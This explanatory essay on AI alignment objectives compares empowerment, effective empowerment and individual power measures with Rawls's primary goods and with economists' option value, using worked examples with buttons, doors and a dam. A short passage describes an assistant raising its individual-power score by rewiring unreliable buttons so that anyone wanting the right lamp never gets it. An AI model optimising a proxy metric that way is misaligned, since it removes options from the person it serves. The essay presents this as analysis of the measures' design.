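# Human empowerment and option preservation as AI objectives, compared with Rawls's primary goods

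## Why aim at all-purpose means instead of people's actual goals?

Human empowerment and option preservation are two proposed objectives for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that act on people's behalf. A system built for human empowerment tries to increase what a person can bring about. A system built for option preservation acts so that outcomes the person can reach now stay reachable later. Neither objective is defined by what the person actually wants, unlike the more familiar approach of finding out a user's wishes and carrying them out. The political philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) took a similar approach to judging whether a society treats its members fairly. He compared people's shares of what he called primary goods, such as liberties and income, rather than how satisfied they were.

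Suppose an assistant program has just begun running someone's household. The owner is travelling, and the assistant must decide whether to let the spare room on a two-year lease. An owner who wants money would prefer the rent, while one who wants a study or a child would prefer to keep the room, and an owner who wants money this year may want a study next year. The assistant could try to work out the owner's aims and serve them. Or it could supply all-purpose means, which help a person pursue almost any aim. Here that might be a month-to-month lease, which brings in some rent and which the owner can end at will.

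### Working out the aims

Goal inference treats a person's behaviour as evidence of their aims. An AI assistant starts with a list of possible aims, a probability for each, and a model of how someone with each aim would behave. Suppose it considers the person equally likely to want tea or coffee, and people who want tea reach for the kettle 80 percent of the time, while people who want coffee do so 40 percent of the time. If the person reaches for the kettle, the probability that they want tea rises from one half to two thirds. Assistance games, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, apply this kind of reasoning to cooperation. The person and the assistant both work towards the person's payoff, but at the start only the person knows what it is. The assistant therefore has a reason to watch and to ask before it does anything drastic.

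Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that assistance games need a true utility function (numbers that rank outcomes by how much the person wants them) that the machine can identify. They cite work arguing that human goals change and that behaviour is not enough to identify them. If tea drinkers and coffee drinkers reach for the kettle equally often, a machine that starts with even odds between tea and coffee will still have even odds after watching for a thousand mornings. This is a serious objection to any claim that a machine will find a person's one true goal, but a weaker one against a machine that stays uncertain and hedges. Heitzig and Potham do not treat it as fatal, and suggest a middle ground in which the system starts out ignorant of the person's goals, forms beliefs about them and gives more weight to the likelier ones. A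 designer could shift the system from a pure empowerer towards a pure assistant by changing how fast it learns and unlearns.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, set a more ambitious target than people's present aims. The wiki entry of the same name on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and chooses box A, when the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A respects his decision, while handing him box B respects his volition, because he wanted the diamond. In the formula that LessWrong quotes, the AI would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people they wish to be. It would do this for humanity as a whole and pick out the desires that converge.

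Extrapolation deals with Fred's mistake by asking the machine to know more about him, including how he would change if he learned more. The answer seems hard to check because, unlike a prediction about what tea he will drink tomorrow, it concerns an idealised Fred whom nobody can observe. The proposal also relies on convergence, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls came to hold that even fully rational and reasonable people will go on disagreeing about religion, philosophy and morals. If he was right, better thinking will not remove the need to find a fair way of serving people whose aims differ.

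### Choosing without knowing one's own ends

Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, wanted principles for what he called the basic structure of society, meaning its constitution, economy and other main institutions. His chief opponent was utilitarianism, which would arrange those institutions to maximise people's total or average satisfaction. To find an alternative, he proposed a thought experiment, the original position, in which a group of parties must agree on principles of justice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*, drawing on his later work, compares the parties to trustees for people in the society. A "veil of ignorance" hides every particular fact about those people from them. The parties know economics and psychology in general, but not anyone's class, talents, generation or conception of the good, which is a person's own view of what makes a life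 worth living.

Rawls puts wealth and talent behind the veil of ignorance so that nobody can tailor principles to suit themselves or bargain for an advantage. A party who knew that it represented the rich could hold out for low taxes, and the result would reflect bargaining strength. He hides conceptions of the good for the same reason, because a party who knew that it represented the largest church could hold out for principles that favored that church.

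Another reason, which matters more for AI, is that existing institutions shape people's desires, and those institutions may be unjust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of racial prejudice cultivated by a segregated society. A procedure that takes everyone's desires as given and weighs them equally will carry that prejudice into the laws. Rawls wanted principles that could be used to judge such desires, so he could not let those desires influence his choice of principles.

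Critics, among them Alasdair MacIntyre and Michael Sandel, replied that people cannot choose rationally without knowing their ultimate aims. Rawls's answer is the thin theory of the good, a minimal account of rational aims that identifies which goods everyone has reason to want. Rawls assumes only that each person has some plan of life and pursues it sensibly. A sensible person takes effective means and prefers a plan that achieves everything another does and more. If Paris offers everything a traveller wanted from Rome and more, the traveller should go to Paris. When two plans have the same aims, a sensible person prefers the one more likely to succeed. Rawls argues that anyone who reasons like this will want more means rather than less, other things equal. So the parties know enough to protect their liberties, widen their opportunities and increase their resources, even though they don't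 know what they will use them for.

One of these rules of sensible planning, which Rawls calls postponement, comes close to option preservation. If we may later want one of several things but do not yet know which, we should, other things equal, plan now to keep the alternatives open. On his account, a long-term plan provides for the distant future in general terms, and we fill in the details as we learn more. Rawls offers this as advice to people about their own lives, and it would take a further argument to show that an assistant has a duty to keep someone else's options open.

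Rawls's theory of the good has to be thin because he holds that principles of justice limit which ways of life are acceptable. Deriving those principles from a full account of the good life would therefore be circular, so he assumes only as much about the good as the parties need to choose principles.

### The primary goods and the difference principle

Primary goods are Rawls's list of the all-purpose means by which a just society compares its citizens' shares. The social ones are:

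- basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience, freedom of speech, the vote and protection from arbitrary arrest;
- opportunities, under which his later lists name free choice of occupation;
- the powers and prerogatives that go with offices and positions of responsibility;
- income and wealth;
- the social bases of self-respect, which are the features of institutions that let people feel sure that others respect them and that their plans are worth pursuing.

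Rawls classes health, intelligence and imagination as natural primary goods and leaves them off his list of social primary goods. Institutions influence them but do not distribute them directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by "powers" Rawls means the legal and institutional abilities of an office-holder, such as a judge's authority to decide a case. The AI proposals instead try to measure a general capacity to bring about outcomes.

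Rawls argues that the parties would agree on two principles. Everyone is to have the same basic liberties, as extensive as possible, and ordinarily no gain in wealth can justify giving some of them up. Social and economic inequalities must then meet two conditions: positions must be open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and the inequalities must work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. That last condition is the difference principle. Suppose three economic systems would give the worse-off group and the better-off group shares of 10 and 10, of 12 and 30, and of 11 and 60. The difference principle selects the system with the 12, because no other leaves the worse-off group with more. A rule that maximised the total would select the system with the 60. (The example assumes a way to turn liberties, offices and money into single numbers, and the difficulty of finding one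 is the index problem.)

Rawls compares people by the means they have. His theory, justice as fairness, "does not look behind the use which persons make" of their rights and opportunities. He raises the objection that people find happiness in carrying out their plans, so an estimate of how well they are doing should presumably look at the results. But people who disagree about the good life can still agree on a public measure of what they all normally need. They could not agree in the same way on how to measure success in living, much less on which lives are worth more.

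Like Yudkowsky, Rawls defines a person's good by an idealisation. It is the plan that the person would choose with full awareness of the relevant facts and after careful thought about the consequences, which is close to Fred's volition. But Rawls never asks an institution to compute the plan and deliver it. He uses the idealisation only to argue that people would need liberties, opportunities and income whatever their plan turned out to be. Neither Rawls nor Yudkowsky makes this comparison, but it separates the claim that people have an idealised good from the claim that somebody else should work out what it is.

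### From what everyone wants to what citizens need

In 1971 Rawls justified his list of primary goods by saying that a rational person wants them whatever else he or she wants. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers soon responded with counterexamples, describing plans of life for which one or another of the goods has no use. A monk under a vow of poverty, for example, would have no use for wealth. Rawls had partly anticipated this objection. He conceded that some people, for religious or other reasons, might not want more of these goods, and replied that nobody would force them to accept more.

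Rawls later found a deeper fault, which he described in a preface dated 1990. The book had left unclear whether something counts as a primary good solely because of the natural facts of human psychology or also because of a moral ideal of the person. He settled on the moral ideal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the change to his 1980 essay *Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory*. From then on, Rawls gives the parties an interest in developing two "moral powers", the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good. Primary goods become what people need as free and equal citizens who cooperate over a whole life, which he distinguishes from what they happen to prefer.

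The revised argument deals with the monk better than the old one did. He may have no use for a choice of occupation today, but he is a citizen who can revise his conception of the good, and if he loses his faith at fifty he will need to be able to leave the monastery and find work. This makes the argument useful to anyone who worries about changing aims. But while the 1971 claim rested on what people want and could be checked against the facts, the later one rests on an ideal of citizenship, and somebody who rejects the ideal has no particular reason to accept the list. The later argument is also narrower, since it covers only what people need as members of a political society, and not what they need from a friend, a doctor or a household assistant.

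### The parallel with AI

The designer of an AI assistant is in some ways like a party in Rawls's original position. The designer must decide what the system will provide before knowing whom it will serve or what those people will want, and can choose things that help with almost any aim. Heitzig and Potham take this idea furthest. Their robot neither knows the actual goals of the humans around it nor forms beliefs about them. It considers a wide range of possible human goals and tries to increase people's ability to attain them. Their working hypothesis is that a robot without this knowledge can be useful as well as safe. So far they have supported it with proofs about small model situations and have left tests with real people to future work.

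A search found no paper that argues at length for the parallel between primary goods and AI objectives. Heitzig and Potham take their inspiration from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, whose capability approach looks at what a person is really able to do or be rather than at the means the person holds. Others have brought Rawls into AI for different purposes. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) considers his principles as an alternative to averaging people's utilities, and compares its own weighting function to progressive taxation. But it still measures well-being by the utility values that people assign, so it adopts Rawls's concern for the worst off without his primary goods. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that AI systems could themselves benefit from primary goods, because these goods help whoever has ends to pursue, whether or not pleasant experiences come with them.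 It therefore treats the machine as a recipient of such goods, whereas the empowerment proposals treat it as a provider. The parallel is thus a reconstruction from separate literatures and should not be attributed to Rawls or to Heitzig and Potham.

Two differences limit the comparison with Rawls. First, Rawls imposes ignorance on his parties for a moral reason, to make their agreement fair. An assistant may simply not know what its owner wants, and could partly fix that by asking her. If she has said clearly that she wants a study, fairness to her gives the assistant no reason to disregard it. Second, Rawls restricted his principles to the design of basic institutions. He says they do not cover someone deciding how to divide goods among needy people he knows, and he warns that intuitions about one case may be a poor guide to the other. A household assistant with a single known owner is therefore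 outside their scope. A system that shapes the prospects of millions of strangers looks much more like an institution, so the comparison fits it better.

### States, actions, policies and bits

The AI proposals use the terms "state", "action" and "world model". A state is one complete way things can be, in as much detail as the system represents. If a person is in a hall with four doors, each leading to a different room, the state includes where the person is and which doors are open. An action is something a person or machine can do in a state, such as walking through a door or locking it. A world model is the system's representation of the possible states, the actions available in each, and how likely each next state is once everybody has acted.

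A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, the probability of each action. "Walk through the nearest open door" and "pick an open door at random" are both policies. Heitzig and Potham represent a goal as the set of states in which the person would have what he or she wants, and they assume that people follow different policies for different goals. Their robot therefore needs to know how someone who wanted to reach the garden would behave, even though it doesn't try to find out whether this person wants to reach it. An error in its model of human behaviour could mislead it, much as a wrong figure for coffee drinkers would mislead the assistant with the kettle.

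These proposals use the bit as their unit. One bit is a choice between two possibilities, and each doubling of the number of possibilities adds another bit. In Heitzig and Potham's measure, a person who can attain any one of *k* different goals for certain has log₂ *k* bits. If each goal is to be in a different one of the four rooms, a person in the hall with every door open has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two of the doors are locked, the person has 1 bit. If only one door is open, the person has no choice and therefore log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

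## How can an AI measure what a person is able to bring about?

A measure of what a person can bring about has to account for actions that fail and actions that make no difference. A key can jam, for example, and two different applications can both be refused. Counting the rooms a person can enter works when every open door leads where it should, but most actions are less reliable. Research on AI assistance offers three measures that account for this: empowerment, effective empowerment and individual power. They differ greatly in how much the AI must know about the person.

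One small example can illustrate all of them. A person faces two buttons and two lamps. The left button should light the left lamp, and the right button the right lamp. The person presses one button once, one lamp comes on, and nothing else happens. What the person can bring about depends on how well the buttons work.

### The most that actions can convey

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted a single measure of how good a situation is for any creature or machine. They gave the examples of sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's social status and money in a person's bank account, each of which gives its owner more options. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a survey also titled *Empowerment*, expect most readers to agree on whether they would rather be rich or poor, healthy or sick, free or imprisoned, because it is better to be prepared, other things equal. Wealth,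 health and liberty are among Rawls's primary goods, so this research starts from an observation much like the one he made in 1971, though it aimed to explain how organisms behave and to give machines a general motive. The agent in this early work measures its own options, whereas an assistant applies the same formula to somebody else's.

Klyubin and colleagues use information theory, the mathematics of communication, to measure what a person can bring about. They reject a simple count of the available actions because different actions can have the same result, and one action can have different results on different occasions. For example, a reader who turns a page with the left hand ends up at the same page as one who uses the right. Instead, they treat actions as messages that the world carries into the future and may garble. A message arrives intact if someone who saw only the later state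 could tell exactly what the person had done.

Mutual information is the average number of bits that the later state supplies about the action. Suppose the person presses each button half the time, and an onlooker can see the lamps but not the buttons. Before a lamp comes on, the onlooker has 1 bit of uncertainty about which button the person will press. If the buttons never fail, the lamp removes all of it, so the mutual information is 1 bit. For less reliable buttons we need the formula:

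MI(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s | a) log₂ [ p(s | a) / p(s) ]

Here p(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, p(s | a) is the probability that state s follows that action, and p(s) is the overall probability of state s. The sum runs over all pairs of actions and states.

If the buttons work 90 percent of the time and light the wrong lamp otherwise, the correct lamp contributes log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits, whenever it lights. The wrong lamp contributes log₂(0.1/0.5), or about −2.32 bits, because it misleads the onlooker. The average is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32, or about 0.53 bits. One failure in ten therefore removes almost half the information, because nobody can tell which presses failed. If a failed press left both lamps dark instead, the mutual information would be 0.9 bits. If a coin toss decides which lamp lights, whichever button is pressed, p(s | a) equals p(s), every logarithm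 is zero, and the mutual information is 0.

Mutual information also depends on how often the person presses each button. When somebody always presses the left one, the lamp tells the onlooker nothing new, however good the wiring. Empowerment removes this dependence by taking the highest value that any pattern of pressing could produce:

empowerment = the maximum of MI(A; S) over all choices of p(a)

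Information theorists call this maximum the channel capacity. With two equally reliable buttons, pressing each half the time achieves it. Empowerment is therefore 1 bit for buttons that never fail, about 0.53 bits for buttons that work 90 percent of the time, and 0 for buttons whose outcome is a coin toss.

This holds even if nobody presses at random. The pattern that achieves the maximum is used only to score the situation, and *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, a 2014 paper on the same measure, stresses that even an agent driven by empowerment will act differently from this pattern. A person who lights the left lamp every evening for forty years still has 1 bit of empowerment, because the other lamp was always available.

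The full definition covers a sequence of *n* actions and the state that results. For example, suppose a person on an open floor of square tiles can stay put or move to one of the four neighbouring tiles at each step. One step can end on any of 5 tiles, which gives log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. Two steps allow 25 sequences, but these end on only 13 different tiles, so two-step empowerment is log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits. In the corner of a room, two steps can reach only 6 tiles, which gives log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits. An assistant could therefore raise a person's empowerment by moving furniture that blocks their way.

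Klyubin and colleagues count a result only if the agent's own senses register it. A neurosurgeon may notice that you can make a particular neuron fire, but if you never perceive any effect, you will never know you have this control. Work on assistants usually measures influence over the state in the AI's world model instead, which can include changes the person never notices. Both versions count influence whether or not it is useful. If a creature that lives in total darkness can produce a flash that its own eyes detect, the flash adds to its empowerment even if it serves no purpose.

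### The information in what people actually do

Finding the maximum is hard because, in theory, an assistant must consider every pattern of action, including ones the person has never tried, and know what would follow from each. On the tiled floor, ten steps allow nearly ten million sequences. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, instead attribute the difficulty to the optimisation problem being non-convex, which means that a search can get stuck on a lower peak. For a single choice this seems to be mistaken, because mutual information is a concave function of the frequencies with which the person takes each action, so it has no lower peaks.

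Myers, Ellis, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, avoid the maximum altogether. Their measure, effective empowerment, uses the mutual information between the person's present action and a future state, given how the person and the assistant now behave. They pick the future state at random. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the look-ahead has a 10 percent chance of stopping at each step, so it averages about ten steps. They then add up the information over time:

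effective empowerment = the expected value of Σ γᵗ MI(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

In this formula, aₜ is the person's action at step t, sₜ is the state at that step, and s⁺ is the randomly chosen later state. The factor γᵗ gives later steps less weight. Because the sum includes later steps, an assistant can raise it by helping the person reach situations where his actions will matter, as well as by making his actions matter now.

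With one press, effective empowerment has only one term. A person who presses each button equally often has 1 bit if the buttons never fail and about 0.53 bits if they work 90 percent of the time, the same as before. But a person who presses the left button nine times out of ten has only 0.47 bits with perfect buttons, and a person who always presses it has none, even if they want only the left lamp and get it every time.

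Myers and colleagues see this dependence on behaviour as an advantage, because the assistant then supports the kinds of action that people really take instead of opening up possibilities that nobody wants. But it also means that options people seldom use count for very little. If a person leaves a building by the fire exit on one day in a thousand and by the front door otherwise, the choice of exit carries about 0.01 bits, so an assistant that blocked the fire exit would hardly lower the score. Much of what Rawls wanted to protect is also seldom used, since most people rarely need their protection against arbitrary arrest or their freedom to change religion.

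Effective empowerment is easier to estimate because the assistant can work from a record of what has happened. An earlier shortcut, which Myers and colleagues attribute to Du and co-workers, was to simulate random actions and measure how widely the final states varied. That works only where the world adds little randomness. If the person presses at random, perfect buttons and coin-tossing buttons both light each lamp half the time, so the variation is the same.

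The newer method trains a neural network to score how well a later state fits an earlier situation, both with and without taking account of the person's action. Through contrastive learning, the network learns to match each situation with the future that followed it and to reject futures taken from other moments. Once it does this well, the difference between the two scores estimates the logarithm in the mutual information formula, which measures how much more likely the later state becomes once we know what the person did. The estimate may be too high or too low by a fixed amount. This error doesn't affect comparisons between the assistant's possible policies, because it shifts them all equally, but it makes the raw figure an unreliable measure of how many bits of empowerment a person has.

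### The chance of reaching a goal

The information measures contain no goals. Heitzig and Potham object that power is, in large part, the ability to attain goals, and they build their measure from the chance of doing so. As before, a goal is a set of states. Goal-attainment capability, C(s, g), is the discounted probability that a person who starts in state s reaches goal g if he or she pursues it. The definition has three cases:

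- C(s, g) = 1 if state s already meets the goal.
- C(s, g) = 0 if s is a final state that does not meet it.
- Otherwise, C(s, g) = γ × the average of C(s′, g) over the possible next states s′.

The average uses the probabilities that apply when the person acts like somebody who wants g and the assistant follows its own policy. An equation that calculates a state's value from the values of the states that follow it is called a Bellman equation. This one is truncated because the calculation stops once the person reaches the goal.

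Suppose a visitor wants to reach a garden behind two doors. Each door takes one step and opens with probability 0.9, and the attempt ends if a door stays shut. Let the discount factor γ be 0.99. In the garden, the visitor's capability is 1. At the second door it is 0.99 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.891, and at the first door it is 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.891, or about 0.79. The calculation works backwards from the goal, which makes it quick in a small world model.

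Heitzig and Potham give six axioms for this measure. For example, capability must be zero when the person has no chance of reaching the goal, and it may depend on the future only through the capabilities at the next step. The axioms allow more than one formula. The system may transform the capabilities before averaging them and transform the result afterwards, so a measure that penalized risky routes more heavily would also qualify. Heitzig and Potham choose the plain average because it is the simplest option, and they describe this choice as pragmatic.

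Some goals concern a whole course of events, such as eating an apple after finishing the coffee, or never entering a certain room. These goals can't be expressed as sets of ordinary states. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show that the same equation still works if each state includes a record of the events that led to it.

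### From many capabilities to one number

A person has a capability for every possible goal, and the assistant needs a single score. Heitzig and Potham call that score individual power:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The sum runs over all possible goals, and the exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1. Most of this formula follows from seven axioms. The first, I1, makes all goals count equally, which is a large assumption. The others determine how the capabilities combine.

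Axiom I2 requires that power rise whenever the capability for any goal rises, without sudden jumps. Under I3, an independence condition, if a person is equally able to reach the garden in two situations, the level of that ability does not affect which situation ranks higher. Together with I1, these axioms imply that the measure transforms each capability in the same way, adds the results, and perhaps transforms the total. Under I4, adding a goal that the person cannot reach does not change their power, so an unreachable goal must contribute zero and the same formula must apply however many goals are listed. Without I4, a designer could alter people's scores by listing unreachable goals.

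I5 expresses a preference for reliability. Suppose a person has a 60 percent chance of attaining one goal and a 40 percent chance of attaining another. Under I5, changing these to 90 and 10 percent must increase the person's power. This reverses the Pigou–Dalton principle of welfare economics, which counts a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one as an improvement. Here the transfer is from the harder goal to the easier one, and both goals belong to the same person. The function applied to each capability therefore has to be convex, meaning that it rises ever more steeply.

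Under I6, multiplying all capabilities by the same factor must not change which of two situations ranks higher. For example, if everything took a day longer, discounting would reduce every capability by the same factor. The only convex functions that satisfy I6 and give zero for an unreachable goal are powers with an exponent above 1. Under I7, power over unrelated parts of life must add up, so someone with 1 bit of power over the kitchen and 2 bits over the doors has 3 bits in all. Chances of success in unrelated matters multiply, and a logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so the measure needs a logarithm on the outside.

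The axioms do not fix the value of ζ. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2, mainly for symmetry. A person with full control over *k* outcomes scores log₂ *k* bits, as with the rooms. If the same outcome happens whatever the person does, the score is 0. If chance picks one of the *k* outcomes and the person has no influence, the score is (1 − ζ) log₂ *k*. They describe this last situation as one in which "nature" has all the power, and argue that its score should be as far below zero as the score for full control is above it, which requires ζ = 2.

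### The two buttons compared

Now suppose the possible goals are "the left lamp is lit" and "the right lamp is lit", and γ is 1, so there is no discounting. Buttons that never fail give a capability of 1 for each goal, so individual power is log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. Buttons that work 90 percent of the time give log₂(0.9² + 0.9²) = log₂ 1.62, or about 0.70 bits. Coin-tossing buttons give log₂(0.25 + 0.25) = −1 bit. The table adds two more pairs of buttons. Its column for effective empowerment assumes the person presses each button equally often.

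| Buttons | Empowerment (bits) | Effective empowerment (bits) | Individual power with ζ = 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never fail | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Work 90% of the time | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Work 70% of the time | 0.12 | 0.12 | −0.03 |
| Both always light the left lamp | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The negative scores require an exception to Heitzig and Potham's rule that every state must meet at least one possible goal. In the example, the starting state meets none because neither lamp is lit. Adding the goal "both lamps are off" would satisfy the rule, but it would also add 1 to every sum, because the person has attained that goal before pressing anything. Perfect buttons would then score 1.58 bits, two buttons that both light the left lamp would score 1, and coin-tossing buttons would score 0.58. The order would stay the same, but full control would be further above the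 fixed outcome than pure chance is below it. The symmetry argument for ζ = 2 therefore depends on suspending a rule that the theory otherwise relies on.

The choice of ζ sets how much reliability a person must give up before a choice stops being worth having. Empowerment is higher for two buttons that work 70 percent of the time than for two that both light the left lamp, since the unreliable pair gives the person some influence. Individual power is higher for the pair that lights the left lamp. An assistant would therefore score slightly higher on individual power by rewiring both unreliable buttons to the left lamp, and anybody who wanted the right lamp would then never get it. With ζ = 2, this happens whenever the buttons work less than about 71 percent of the time. The threshold is about 53 percent with ζ = 1.1 and about 79 percent with ζ = 3. Some preference for reliability is reasonable,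 because people cannot plan around a tool that often fails. But we cannot work out from symmetry or mathematical convenience how much choice people would trade for it.

### What the assistant has to know about the person

To compute empowerment, an AI needs a list of the actions open to the person and a world model that predicts their effects, including how the AI itself will respond. It needs no information about the person's habits, skills or wishes. To compute effective empowerment, it needs to observe the person's actions, which Myers and colleagues name as one of the main limitations of their approach. For example, a camera may show that someone has walked to the window but not whether she has decided to open it. Individual power requires the most information, namely the list of possible goals and the model of goal-directed behaviour described earlier.

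The difference shows up if an electrician crosses the wires, so that the left button always lights the right lamp and the right button always lights the left. Empowerment is still 1 bit, because the lamp still reveals which button the person pressed. Effective empowerment is also unchanged if the person keeps pressing both buttons equally often. But a person who doesn't know about the swap now fails every time, so both capabilities are zero and individual power falls to minus infinity, the logarithm of zero. Once the person learns about the swap, individual power returns to 1 bit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that swapping which outcome goes with which goal doesn't change how much information events carry about a person's goal, but can reduce every capability to zero.

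Heitzig and Potham suggest modelling people as acting partly from habit and partly by imperfect calculation. The calculating part follows a Boltzmann policy, which makes better actions more likely but not certain. An action's probability is proportional to e^(βv), where v is its chance of success and β measures how rational the person is. With perfect buttons and β = 2, the person presses the correct button about 88 percent of the time, so individual power is about 0.63 bits instead of 1. Such slips lower the score just as faults in the machine do, so an assistant can raise it by repairing the buttons or by labelling them more clearly, whereas labels have no effect on empowerment.

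Individual power draws on Sen most clearly here, since it falls when someone cannot use a button that works. Empowerment is closer to Rawls's approach of counting the means themselves, because every working button adds to it whether or not the person knows what the button is for.

Including a model of the person makes the score more informative only if the model is accurate. In the 2025 version of their work, Heitzig and Potham had the robot assume that people expect whichever of its permitted actions would hurt them most, and plan accordingly. They say they chose this assumption to encourage the robot to make promises, not because it is realistic. A robot that promises to label its buttons correctly rules out the worst case, so the modelled person does better. This may be good design, but a score based on a deliberately pessimistic assumption doesn't simply measure what people can do. Empowerment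 needs no such assumption because it leaves out people's abilities altogether, but its figures can therefore be just as far from what a real person could achieve.

### How far individual power and empowerment agree

Heitzig and Potham prove in their Proposition 3 that individual power with ζ = 1 is at least as large as empowerment when a single choice leads straight to a final state. The result assumes that each final state counts as a separate goal and that the person always takes the action most likely to attain the goal being pursued. For buttons that work 90 percent of the time, individual power with ζ = 1 is log₂ 1.8, or about 0.85 bits, compared with 0.53 bits of empowerment.

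For larger values of ζ, the proposition compares individual power with a reduced form of empowerment:

the maximum over p(a) of [ MI(A; S) − (ζ − 1) H(S | A) ]

H(S | A) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know the action. For the 90 percent buttons it is about 0.47 bits. With ζ = 2, the reduced figure is 0.53 − 0.47 = 0.06 bits, well below the individual power of 0.70. The reduced figure and the individual power are both 1 for perfect buttons and both −1 for coin-tossing buttons.

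The proposition does not imply that individual power always exceeds ordinary empowerment. The 70 percent buttons are a counterexample when ζ = 2, because individual power is −0.03 bits and empowerment is 0.12 bits. The result also fails if the person makes mistakes. Someone who presses the wrong one of two perfect buttons 30 percent of the time has an individual power of about 0.49 bits even with ζ = 1, while empowerment is still 1 bit. For longer sequences of choices, Heitzig and Potham only conjecture a similar inequality.

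Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a bound in the opposite direction, which also covers sequences of choices. Suppose that no two goals can be attained together and that none has been attained at the start. If the person would usually attain whichever goal he pursued, then an onlooker can usually tell from the outcome which goal it was. That information could only have reached the outcome through the person's actions, so those actions must have had some influence on it. High individual power therefore guarantees a minimum of empowerment. For the 90 percent buttons with ζ = 1, that minimum is 0.53 bits, which is also the exact value.

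They also compared the measures in 50,000 randomly generated situations, each with eight actions and five possible outcomes. Every outcome was a goal, ζ was 1, and the simulated person always took the best action. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits and individual power 1.228 bits. The reported rank correlation implies that the two measures ranked roughly four out of five pairs of situations in the same order. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that these conditions favour agreement, because any outcome the person can influence is a goal.

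Without that condition, the measures can favour opposite choices. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a robot that must choose between two settings for a person with four possible goals and three steps in which to act. In the first setting, the person can flip any one of seven switches, or none, at each step. That makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 distinguishable courses of events, or 9 bits of empowerment (in a version of the measure that counts the whole course of events, not only the final state). But he cannot reach any of his goals, whatever he does with the switches. In the second setting, the switches don't work, but he can reach whichever goal he pursues. There are only 13 courses of events, since he can reach any of four goals at any of three steps or reach none, so empowerment is about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised empowerment would therefore choose the first setting.

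## What does it take for an AI to keep people's options open?

An assistant can increase the number of things a person is able to do while taking away something they could do before. Suppose it bricks up one of the four doors in a hall and adds two new ones. The person in the hall can now enter five rooms instead of four, so his empowerment rises from 2 bits to about 2.32. But if the bricked-up door led to the nursery, he may not welcome the change. An assistant that left the walls alone would have avoided this loss, but without adding any options. Option preservation therefore needs a separate measure that counts each loss without offsetting it against gains elsewhere. It also needs an account of why an open option is worth anything, which economists worked out in the 1970s.

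### What an open option is worth

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied irreversible decisions to develop land. The economist Claude Henry published a related analysis the same year. Suppose a dam worth 10 would permanently flood a valley. If left alone, the valley is equally likely to be worth 20 or 0, depending on whether its plants yield a useful drug. An owner who must decide now can expect 10 on average either way. An owner who can first find out about the plants will keep the valley if it is worth 20 and build the dam if it is worth 0. Waiting is therefore worth 15 on average, 5 more than deciding now.

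Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general form, which for the dam is:

option value = E[max(build, preserve)] − max(E[build], E[preserve])

E stands for the average over everything that may turn out to be true. The owner learns before choosing in the first term and after choosing in the second. The first term can't be smaller than the second, because an owner who learns first can ignore what she learned and choose as she would have without it. The result doesn't require her to dislike risk.

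The whole gain from waiting comes from learning. Suppose the botanists' report on the valley is right three times in four. After a favourable report the valley is worth 15 on average, so she keeps it, and after an unfavourable one it is worth 5, so she builds. Waiting is then worth 12.5, and the option adds 2.5. If the report is no better than a coin toss, the option adds nothing. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whether or not anybody developed the land. If people learn about a project mainly by starting it, an owner who waits may find out very little.

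The dam example also treats waiting as free. If waiting costs 6 whatever the owner decides afterwards, it is worth only 9, and she should decide at once. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, discusses a harder case, in which acting and waiting each keep one option open but close another. Money a government spends on climate policy now can't be used elsewhere, but if it postpones the spending, the warming that builds up in the meantime may be irreversible too.

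The size of option value varies widely. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, by contrast, the value of being able to learn before deciding came to more than three quarters of what they would pay for the improvement. An assistant can't draw a general rule from these results for how much rent to forgo when it chooses a month-to-month lease over a two-year one.

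An assistant is also in a worse position than the owner of the valley, who knows what she is waiting to find out and can put numbers on the outcomes. The assistant is unsure what somebody else will want and may have no numbers to use. AI researchers have mostly responded by leaving out the values of the outcomes and asking how much of what was attainable still is.

### Counting what becomes unreachable

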